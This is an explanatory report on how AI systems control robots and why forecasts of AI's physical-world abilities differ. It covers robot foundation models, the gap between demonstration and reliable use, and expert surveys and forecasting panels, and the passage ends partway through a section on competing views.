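# AI in the physical world: why forecasts of it differ so widely

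## What it means for AI to act in the physical world

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as a machine that can sense itself or its surroundings and physically affect them. Self-driving cars, drones, factory arms and humanoids (human-shaped machines) all qualify. A robot doesn't need AI, since early robotic vacuum cleaners had none and surgeons steer surgical robots by hand. When an AI system does control a robot, the system's embodied capability is what it can do through that robot.

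Forecasts of when AI will match human workers at physical tasks range from a few years to many decades, although AI already outperforms people at much digital work. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same words for different things.

An AI system can also affect the physical world without a robot, by operating networked machinery or by persuading or paying a person to do something. Physical reach includes these routes as well as robots, so a system with almost no embodied capability may still have considerable physical reach.

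### Getting there and handling things

Locomotion means moving the body, on wheels, legs or rotors, without falling or getting stuck. Navigation means finding a way from one place to another around obstacles. Manipulation means moving or reshaping objects, and it is called dexterous when the result depends on contact, force and fine positioning. A robot can be good at one of these skills without being good at the others. A wheeled delivery robot moves easily but must still navigate a street full of pedestrians. The Chinese company Unitree has shown its humanoid walking for hours through snow at −47 °C, which is impressive locomotion but involved no manipulation.

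Epoch AI, a research group, graded robots on a set of concrete tasks and found navigation the most mature of the abilities it examined, mainly because navigation tolerates error. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces to manage, and practice in simulation carries over to it more reliably. The same contrast appears in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

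Clearing a table shows why physical tasks are difficult for a robot. *π0* (2024), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its first general-purpose control model, includes a version of this task in which the robot puts dishes, cups and cutlery into one bin and rubbish into another. The robot has to perceive what is on the table, including a fork half hidden under a napkin or a cup that still has coffee in it. It has to decide which things are rubbish, what to pick up first and whether to stack the plates. To pick up a plate, it has to bring two fingers to the rim, close them hard enough to hold the plate but gently enough not to chip it, notice if the plate starts to slip, and lift it without knocking a glass off the table. Physical Intelligence reported that its robot sometimes stacked several dishes to carry them together, and shook scraps off a plate into the rubbish before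 putting the plate away.

A language model that can read images could handle much of the perceiving and deciding, since a photograph of the table contains most of the information it needs. Acting also depends on things a photograph does not show, such as how heavy the cup is and how slippery its handle is. The robot finds these out only by touching the cup, and then has a fraction of a second to adjust.

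### Scripts, remote operators and autonomy

Three robots that look identical in a video may work differently. A scripted robot repeats motions an engineer programmed. A teleoperated robot is controlled remotely by a person, either to get the work done or to record training data. An autonomous robot, as Epoch AI uses the term, perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts without human control.

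By that definition, the large majority of industrial robots now installed are not autonomous. A welding arm on a car line makes the same weld on the same joint thousands of times, and it needs almost no perception because the factory delivers each car body to the same spot. Manufacturers removed the variation instead of building machines that could cope with it. This was a sensible choice and often still is. Epoch AI judges that purpose-built automation will outperform a learning robot that has mastered only one task. But Physical Intelligence points out that even simple scripted behaviours take extensive manual engineering, and that scripting a robot for a messy home is infeasible.

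The number of installed robots is a poor measure of what AI can do in the physical world. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that South Korea has about 1,012 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, but that number would be much the same if none of those robots used AI.

Many working systems combine autonomy with remote operation. Loki Robotics, a cleaning-robot company, says it ran eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, and that many unusual situations required a remote operator. Forecasters have to specify how much of this help an "autonomous" robot can receive.

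### How a robot learns a task

Engineers call the program that controls a learning robot a policy. It takes in what the robot observes and outputs what the robot should do next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ at time t contains the camera images, the instruction in words and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The output Aₜ is a "chunk", a short sequence of H future actions from aₜ to aₜ₊H₋₁.

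The most common way to obtain such a policy is imitation learning. A person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces commands close to the recorded ones when given the recorded observations. For a narrow task, this can take little data. ACT, an influential method that introduced chunks, learned fine two-armed skills from 50 demonstrations. The weakness of imitation learning is that small errors compound. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from anything in the recordings, the next command is slightly less accurate, which takes the robot further from the situations it was trained on.

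Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn from its own attempts. The system scores each attempt, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

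Trial and error on real hardware is slow, and failures break things. Developers therefore do much of it in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. However, performance drops when a skill learned in simulation runs on a real robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Virtual friction, cloth and liquids only approximate the real ones, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review concludes that simulations stay useful only when engineers calibrate them against extensive real-world data.

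Until recently, developers trained a separate policy for each robot and each task. A robot foundation model replaces that with one large model, pretrained on broad data and then adapted. The commonest kind is the vision-language-action model, and π0 is a good example of how developers build one:

1. They start from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text on the web what a plate is and what "put it in the bin" means. For π0 this was a fairly small model of 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).
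2. They continue training on robot recordings, about 10,000 hours of them for π0, including the company's own data from eight different robots. The model learns to produce motor commands as well as words.
3. For a hard task such as laundry, they fine-tune the model on a smaller set of high-quality recordings of that task.

RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, turned a language model's output into movement by expressing robot actions as text tokens, the units in which a language model writes. Dividing movement into steps this way is slow and too coarse for quick, delicate work. π0 instead uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a smooth motion like those in its training data. Flow matching also helps when demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators reached to the left of a jug and half to the right, a model trained to output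 the average would reach straight into the jug, whereas one using flow matching can reach to one side.

Chunks help with speed. π0's robots need up to 50 commands a second, but large networks often compute only a few times a second. If each chunk holds 50 commands, one computation covers a second of motion, but the robot may spend part of that second acting on an old camera image of the table.

Physical Intelligence compared π0 with a version that had no vision-language pretraining on web data, and the full model scored more than twice as high on average across five tasks. The version without pretraining was also much smaller (470 million parameters), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, Epoch AI found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

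Developers hope for transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A table-clearing robot is of little use to a restaurant if it fails when the plates change. Physical Intelligence built a later model, π0.5, to work in homes that were not in its training data, and reported that it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms there, though it "does not always succeed on the first try".

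Vision-language-action models now compete with world-action models, which build on video generators and predict what the cameras will see next along with the actions to take. More surprisingly, they also compete with general-purpose AI models that have had no robot training, as *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. The model received camera views, the positions of the robot's hands and mobile base, and notes on one demonstration of each task, and it issued target positions for the hands. Overall, GPT-6 Astra was competitive with policies trained on thousands of demonstrations. It did badly on tasks that need precise contact, partly because it went too long between looks at the scene.

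This matters for forecasting because it weakens the old assumption that progress in robots must wait for progress in robot data. If general-purpose models keep gaining physical skill as they improve, robots could advance at the faster pace of digital AI. The weak results on precise contact are a reason to doubt that progress will be even across tasks.

### Four milestones that forecasts run together

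People can answer "When will robots be able to fold laundry?" differently because they interpret the question differently. In 2024 Physical Intelligence published an uncut video of a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes into a stack, so if one demonstration is enough, robots can already do it. Someone who takes the question to be about robots in ordinary homes can accept the video as genuine and still answer 2045.

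A **demonstration** shows that a machine can do a task at least once, usually in a setting its makers chose. **Reliable performance** means doing the task repeatedly under the conditions of real use, with few failures and little human help. The gap between the two is easy to underestimate. Suppose a robot handles each object on a table correctly 96% of the time, that failures are independent and that it never recovers from one. It will clear a table of twenty objects only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). If it handles each object correctly 99.9% of the time, it will clear the table 98% of the time.

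A recent factory trial falls between these two milestones. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented as the company's most capable. Humanoids running it sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is a good result in a real factory, but *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026) pointed out that Google had not disclosed the number of trials, the hours of continuous operation or how often people had to step in, and that one successful sorting run is not the same as thousands of hours of steady operation.

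**Affordable deployment** comes when a customer is better off with the robot than without it, after paying for the machine, its maintenance and the people who step in when it gets stuck. Epoch AI lists humanoids from $13,500 to $130,000. Speed also matters, because robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person. Epoch AI argues that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for this. That holds at the fast end of the range, where 20 hours yield nearly seven hours' worth of human work, but at the slow end they yield two.

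**Wide use** means that machines do a large share of a given kind of work across an economy. Epoch AI's five-grade scale starts at early research and ends at production deployment, so a robot used in only a handful of warehouses can receive the top grade. Wide use depends on what robots can do, how many of them factories can build, and how quickly buyers reorganise around them. Robotic vacuum cleaners, for example, reached wide use with very modest abilities.

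Many of the best-known failed predictions concerned this last milestone. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of them, including a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. These failures are good grounds for caution about household adoption dates, but weaker evidence about when a laboratory will first demonstrate a given skill.

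### Two kinds of spread

Even forecasts of the same milestone can be spread out in two ways. Disagreement between forecasters is how far apart their central estimates are, while uncertainty within a forecaster is how wide one person's range of possible dates is.

In this made-up example, three people forecast when robots will clear the tables in most of a country's restaurants. Each person gives the years by which they think there is a 25%, 50% (the median) and 75% chance that this will have happened.

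| Forecaster | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Width of own middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Ben | 2032 | 2040 | 2056 | 24 years |
| Cleo | 2045 | 2060 | 2090 | 45 years |

The medians run from 2030 to 2060, a spread of 30 years. Surveys usually report the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, because one extreme answer has little effect on it. With only three medians, a common convention puts the quarter points halfway between neighbours, at 2035 and 2050, so the interquartile range is 15 years. The last column applies the same measure to each person's own probabilities. Ben's own range is longer than the group's.

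Averaging the three people's probabilities gives at least a one-in-three chance that the event happens by 2033 and at least a one-in-four chance that it happens after 2050. That leaves at most about 42% for the years between 2035 and 2050, so it would be a mistake to read "2035 to 2050" as the period in which the event will probably happen.

Either kind of spread can exist without the other. If all three gave Ben's answers, they would agree completely, but each would still be unsure across 24 years. Talking to one another wouldn't narrow that range, so they would have to wait for better evidence. If each instead kept their own median but allowed only a five-year range around it, they would all be confident and would disagree as much as before. At least two of them would have to be badly wrong, and talking might help them find the assumption on which they differ.

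Forecasters can also seem to disagree because they are predicting different milestones. If Ada had predicted when the first restaurants would save money with such robots, and Cleo when most restaurants in the country would, part of the 30 years between their answers would be the time robots take to spread, and they might agree completely on how long that takes.

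## How wide the disagreement is, and whether it is the widest

Forecasts about robots vary widely, but surveys don't show that they vary more than forecasts about other AI abilities. In the largest survey of AI researchers, respondents seem to have disagreed more about when AI would match the best students in a mathematics competition than about when a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop employee.

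In the same survey, the answers to two questions about human-level AI were 69 years apart, probably more because of how the questions were worded than because of robots.

### Tasks and occupations

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

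| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 20 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 79 |

The gap between the 10% and 50% dates is about four times as long for occupations as for tasks. Someone who associates tasks with desk work, and occupations with roofing and nursing, could attribute the extra 59 years to robots.

Much of the extra width comes from distance, though, because forecasts of remote events usually cover more years than forecasts of near ones. The two HLMI dates are 4 and 24 years after the survey, a ratio of 6. The two FAOL dates are 14 and 93 years after it, a ratio of 6.6. In proportion, the two forecasts are almost equally wide.

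The dates in the table also combine disagreement between forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, so the average can be wide because respondents disagreed or because they were individually unsure.

To separate the two, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers. Half of the respondents had named the number of years until they saw a 50% chance of the milestone:

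| Years until a 50% chance | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |

Forecasters disagree widely with each other about both milestones. They disagree more about FAOL, even in proportion, since the 85th percentile is 10 times the 15th, compared with about 7 times for HLMI. Adamczewski also found that respondents split into two large groups on FAOL for the years 2080 and 2100, one giving a probability near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply.

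Many of the researchers may not have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much".

So people really do disagree more about FAOL than about HLMI. But this doesn't tell us much about robots, because HLMI includes robots by definition. A machine that can do every task better than people can also wire a house and repair a roof. The chance that machines can do everything by a given year can't be higher than the chance that they can do the physical part by then:

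P(all tasks by year t) ≤ P(all physical tasks by year t)

Taken literally, the HLMI answers imply at least a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every physical task by 2047. If physical work were what delayed the forecast dates for FAOL, it should have delayed those for HLMI just as much.

Respondents may not have taken the question literally. Some may have read "task" as mental work only, in which case robots could explain the gap after all. Others may have read it as something small and well specified, and the gap would then have little to do with physical work and more to do with the responsibility, judgement and vague expectations that an occupation also involves.

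The questions were also introduced differently. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automatable.

The occupations respondents named are the best clue to what they had in mind. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories, and the most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Science followed with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and sports with 39. Neither construction nor cleaning made the top five. Healthcare includes hands-on work such as surgery, so some respondents were probably thinking about physical skill, but most of these answers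 suggest they were thinking about research, judgement or leadership. On average, respondents expected surgeons to become automatable before AI researchers.

The FAOL date is also unstable. The 50% year was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. An estimate that moves by 48 years in little more than a year is a poor basis for conclusions about any particular technology. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the two milestones.

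### Laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race

Forecasts of particular tasks allow a more direct comparison. Grace and colleagues asked for dates for 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once a top-funded lab would need under a year to build a system for it, whether or not any lab wanted to. Four of the tasks need a robot body:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee
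- assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised robot hardware
- beating the fastest human runners in a 5 km street race, on two legs
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house without further human input

On average, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, including the laundry, LEGO and race tasks. House wiring was the only physical task among the other six. The remaining five were intellectual, such as writing a publishable machine-learning paper and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

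These are average dates, which leave open how much people disagreed. A statistical test in the paper gives a rough answer. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues estimated how far the typical 50% date had moved, with a confidence interval around each estimate. The width of such an interval depends on how scattered the answers were and how many people gave them, approximately as

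width ∝ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ measure the scatter in the two surveys and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. Since the researchers assigned tasks at random, each task had a similar number of respondents. A wider interval therefore mostly indicates more disagreement.

| Task | Physical? | Width of interval (years) | Rank out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | No | 15.7 | 1 |
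| Prove theorems fit for top journals | No | 14.6 | 2 |
| Translate text like a fluent amateur | No | 9.9 | 3 |
| Fold laundry | Yes | 8.1 | 4 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | No | 7.3 | 9 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | Yes | 6.5 | 11 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Yes | 4.3 | 21 |
| Write a good school history essay | No | 2.9 | 30 |

Laundry has one of the wider intervals, but physical tasks as a group do not have unusually wide ones. The two tasks with the widest intervals are both mathematical. How far off the forecasts are doesn't explain this, at least for the Putnam competition. Its average forecast was close to the one for LEGO, but its interval is almost four times as wide.

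The occupations show a similar pattern. The interval is 26.4 years wide for AI researchers, 11.3 for surgeons, 5.1 for truck drivers and 4.9 for retail salespeople. Respondents disagreed far more about automating their own job than about automating truck driving. More people answered these questions, so these widths can be compared with one another but not with those in the table.

This measure is weak because it combines the scatter of two different years and covers only the half of the sample who named years for given probabilities. It also leaves out the most extreme answers, including most of those from people who thought a task would never be feasible. If more people answered "never" for robots than for mathematics, the table doesn't show it. The answers also predate π0 and most of the other robot foundation models, so they don't reflect what researchers think of the current approach.

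The surveys suggest that expectations for physical and digital work have changed differently over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical date for a bestselling novel came forward by six years, while the dates for laundry and LEGO moved by less than a year, well within the margin of error. The date for the race, however, came forward by three and a half years. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier one for AI researchers. This may partly explain why physical forecasts have a reputation for being unusually uncertain. If the expected dates for software keep getting earlier and those for robots don't, the gap between the two grows, even when people disagree no more about robots than before.

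### Digital abilities have divided experts as well

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed group of people about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes more than 300 experts and 60 "superforecasters", who made highly accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. In August and September 2025, the institute asked the panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize.

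In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would contribute to at least one of these problems within 15 years. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower, and another quarter put it at 81% or higher.

Converting these probabilities into dates makes them easier to compare with robot forecasts. Suppose each expert believed that the event was equally likely in every future year until it happened. An expert who gives it a 30% chance by 2040 would then reach 50% in about 2055, one who gives it 60% in about 2037, and one who gives it 81% in about 2032. The middle half of the experts would span 23 years. The assumption is crude, but the calculation shows that experts could be decades apart on a purely intellectual task.

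On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The panel had finished answering about 14 months earlier, on 15 September 2025.

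The experts who gave high probabilities were closer to the truth, but on the same assumption even an expert at the upper quartile would have given only about a 12% chance of a solution so soon. The median expert would have given 7%, and one at the lower quartile 3%. The range between the quartiles was therefore little help in predicting how early the solution would come. Robot forecasts could be wrong by as much, in either direction.

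Experts are also very uncertain about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, even when its definition leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

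The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 measures the typical expert's own uncertainty, so it isn't comparable with the Millennium Prize quartiles, which measure disagreement. It also understates that uncertainty, because it leaves out the chance that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), so AGI is still hard to date even when its definition excludes physical work.

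Forecasts of general AI from different sources disagree even more. In their review of earlier work, Grace and colleagues list central estimates of 2040 and 2060 for general or "transformative" AI from two individual forecasters, and 2043 from a forecasting group. The date on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Forecasts based on explicit models ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. These sources define the milestone differently, and some definitions may include physical work. Still, anyone claiming that robots are the most disputed subject in AI forecasting would have to account for the range of almost a thousand years for AI in general.

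Murphy and colleagues offer a baseline for what is normal. Across all the questions in their report, about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from uncertainty within them. If variation means variance, the split has the form

total variance = variance of the experts' central estimates + average variance of each expert's own distribution

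If differences between the experts' central estimates account for half of the variance, agreeing on one estimate would remove that half. The spread in years is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it would shrink by only about 29% (1 − 1/√2).

Disagreement about robots would be unusual only if more than half of the variation in robot forecasts came from differences between experts. The split in FAOL answers suggests this can happen, since some respondents are confident in answers near zero and others in answers near 100%. But FAOL covers all work, and the list of last occupations shows that respondents were not thinking mainly of manual jobs.

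Experts can also be fairly close on digital milestones. The panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert chose 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, though the median member of the public chose 2037. This milestone is near and measurable, and AI had already made steady progress towards it. A robot milestone with the same properties might produce similar agreement.

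### What the questions add to the spread

Some of the apparent disagreement about robots, and about AI generally, comes from how researchers ask and analyse their questions. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the outcome was within a given number of years. The format shouldn't affect the forecast, but the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore fall on opposite sides of the median because they were asked in different ways.

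The width of the range reflects at least some disagreement, since the 15th and 85th percentiles were still 43 years apart among people who saw the same version of the HLMI question. Adamczewski notes that, given how much the version affects the answers, one could argue that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" and that the width doesn't reflect disagreement at all, but that goes too far.

Analysts' choices affect the distant dates most. Under the original method, the FAOL forecast does not reach 80% until 2843. That date depends heavily on extrapolation, because half of the respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years and the later probabilities came from a fitted curve. When Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and used medians instead of averages, the combined forecast reached 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Even then, the middle half of respondents gave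 full automation by 2048 chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

Vague criteria are a particular problem for robot questions. As of 21 July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new …* put the chance at 74% for a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Some humanoids already sell for less, so the answer depends mainly on what counts as learning a new task. Forecasters might disagree, for example, about whether a robot qualifies if it watches a person wipe a table and then wipes a similar one.

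The 74% also doesn't show how much the 112 people disagree. All of them could think the event fairly likely, or most could feel sure of it while a minority thinks it nearly impossible.

The survey's laundry question is better because it sets a standard for both quality and speed. Physical Intelligence's 2024 video of a robot folding clothes would not be enough to meet it, since the robot would also have to fold as fast as a shop employee, and most robots are still much slower than people. But even this question leaves out how often the robot may fail and how much help it may have.

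Other questions mix capability with adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes one that asks the panel's members what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide. That share depends on permits, fleet sizes and prices as well as on how well the cars drive. Two forecasters could therefore give the same number even if one expects excellent cars and slow regulators while the other expects mediocre cars and regulators eager to approve them.

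Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* goes further by collecting forecasts of how employment in manual jobs will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. One professional forecaster expects effects in the near term, while another considers humanoids still experimental. A third points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots. The first and third forecasters could agree completely about what robots will be able to do.

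Mathematical questions mostly don't have this problem. A proof doesn't have to be manufactured or sold, so a forecast of when AI will find one depends almost entirely on capability. Comparing that forecast with one about robots in ordinary homes makes the physical world look more uncertain than it would if both were about a first success in a laboratory.

Some questions combine physical and digital abilities in a single answer. One LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The slow scenario included both a range of digital skills and factory systems that do specific, repetitive jobs such as handling silicon wafers. No scenario fit a forecaster who expected rapid progress in software and slow progress in robots. Answers to a question like this can't show whether people disagree more about physical or digital abilities.

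That question was also flawed because it asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match, which is a forecast of a vote and not the probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose a panel member thinks slow progress is 70% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "slow" if it happens and 10% otherwise. That member should answer 59% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%), not 70%. Readers pointed out the resulting error in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

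Finally, probably few of the people answering these questions build robots. Grace and colleagues drew their sample from six venues, none of which is a robotics conference. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which included the Millennium Prize question, had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks. Some of the computer scientists may work on robots, but more than half of the respondents were economists or think tank staff.

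It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Outsiders might disagree more because each has seen different videos and news stories, or they might agree more because they all rely on the same ones. Roboticists could be more accurate about grippers but less accurate about how quickly general-purpose models will improve. The dates certainly depend on who answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

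### How far "widest" holds

The claim that disagreement is widest about AI in the physical world is strongest when disagreement is measured in years and the milestone is wide use. Such forecasts include both the time needed to develop the machines and the time they take to spread, which adds uncertainty. But any forecast of wide use has this added uncertainty, including forecasts about software, such as when most hospitals will rely on AI for diagnosis.

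For capability alone, the evidence either suggests that forecasts differ less about physical work than about cognitive work, or is too weak to decide. The 2023 respondents disagreed more about when AI could do mathematics than laundry, and more about when it could do the work of AI researchers than that of surgeons. Forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL) do vary more, but FAOL covers all occupations, so the larger spread can't be attributed to robots alone.

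A more recent argument supports the claim. Disagreement about a milestone ends when someone reaches it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, settled the panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems. As AI reaches more digital milestones, physical ones make up more of the remaining disagreement. Robots' abilities could therefore be the most disputed in December 2026 even though they were not in 2023, and the older surveys can't rule that out.

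Testing this would require pairs of questions that differ only in whether the work is physical. For example, the same people could forecast when a robot will clear restaurant tables and when a program will do a restaurant's accounts, with the same reliability and the same amount of human help. The average forecast dates would have to be similar, so that any difference in disagreement wasn't due to one event being further off. Each person would also have to give a full range and a central estimate. LEAP is well suited to this because its recent waves have covered both robotics and digital work, and many of the same people answer each month.

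## Three views of when capable robots will arrive

In September 2025 two well-known roboticists gave almost opposite forecasts. Sergey Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that five years was "a good median" for when a robot could run a household by itself (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*). Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work, and do it more cheaply, "any time within decades".

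The two milestones differ, and so do the expectations behind them. Levine's household robot would cook, do the laundry and buy the groceries for six months or a year after a single set of instructions. It would need far better hands than Brooks expects robots to have by then.

Other forecasters expect capable robots soon after AI can do most scientific and engineering work, whenever that happens.

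### The case for a few years

Levine's case starts with language models, where developers found in the last decade that a model pretrained on broad data and then fine-tuned did better than one trained from scratch for a single task. Epoch AI sees early evidence that the same is becoming true in robot manipulation. It cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

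Developers disagree about what to pretrain on. Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and the humanoid company Figure start from vision-language models, while Generalist AI relies on a large collection of recordings from real robots. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, described the gain from pretraining in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026). She said a robot that hears "I'm thirsty" can now work out that it should find a drink and pick it up, steps that engineers would have had to "hard-code" three years earlier.

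Nobody can record every task, so pretraining is most useful if robots can combine old skills to do new things. Levine gives the example of a language model that writes a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, although dictionaries use that alphabet almost only for single words. He had seen hints of this ability in robots. One robot folding laundry picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the second back into the bin, which nobody at the company had expected.

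Better evidence came seven months later, in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The company asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. The robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those instructions to train the part of the system that plans, and the robot got better at doing the task alone.

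The company also had the model fold laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms folding anything. The model succeeded about as often as expert human operators did on their first try with the same arms. Those operators averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely.

The laundry result is more convincing because it includes a human comparison. But the model had already learned to fold laundry with other robots and only had to adapt to new arms. Using the air fryer was closer to a new task, but the robot needed coaching, and the training data included two recordings of robots closing air fryers.

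Levine acknowledges that robots have much less data than language models, and he doesn't know how much they will need. But he argues that they don't need all of it in advance. Once a robot is useful enough for customers to want it, its work produces more data, which makes it better and attracts more customers. He therefore cares more about when this "flywheel" starts than about when robots will be finished. In 2025 he hoped to see a useful robot at work within a year or two.

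Patel objected that companies had deployed language models widely without starting any obvious flywheel. Levine replied that developers already study how people use their models and adjust the models accordingly. He also thinks a robot's mistakes are easier to learn from. A badly folded T-shirt is easy to see, and the robot can fold it again, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice the error.

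Funding and hardware prices are also becoming more favorable. Companies working on AI for physical machines raised $16.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to The Deep View's *Physical AI goes from words to worlds*. Levine paid $30,000 for each robot arm when he started his laboratory at Berkeley, and the arms at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000. He expects better AI to lower costs further, because a robot that can see and correct its errors doesn't need the precision of a factory arm.

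These companies benefit when investors believe in early dates. The Deep View gives valuations of $39 billion for Figure and $5.6 billion for Physical Intelligence. Some executives are much more optimistic than Levine. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, mentions one who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, or roughly 13 million. Others in the business are more cautious. Brooks also quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, who compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

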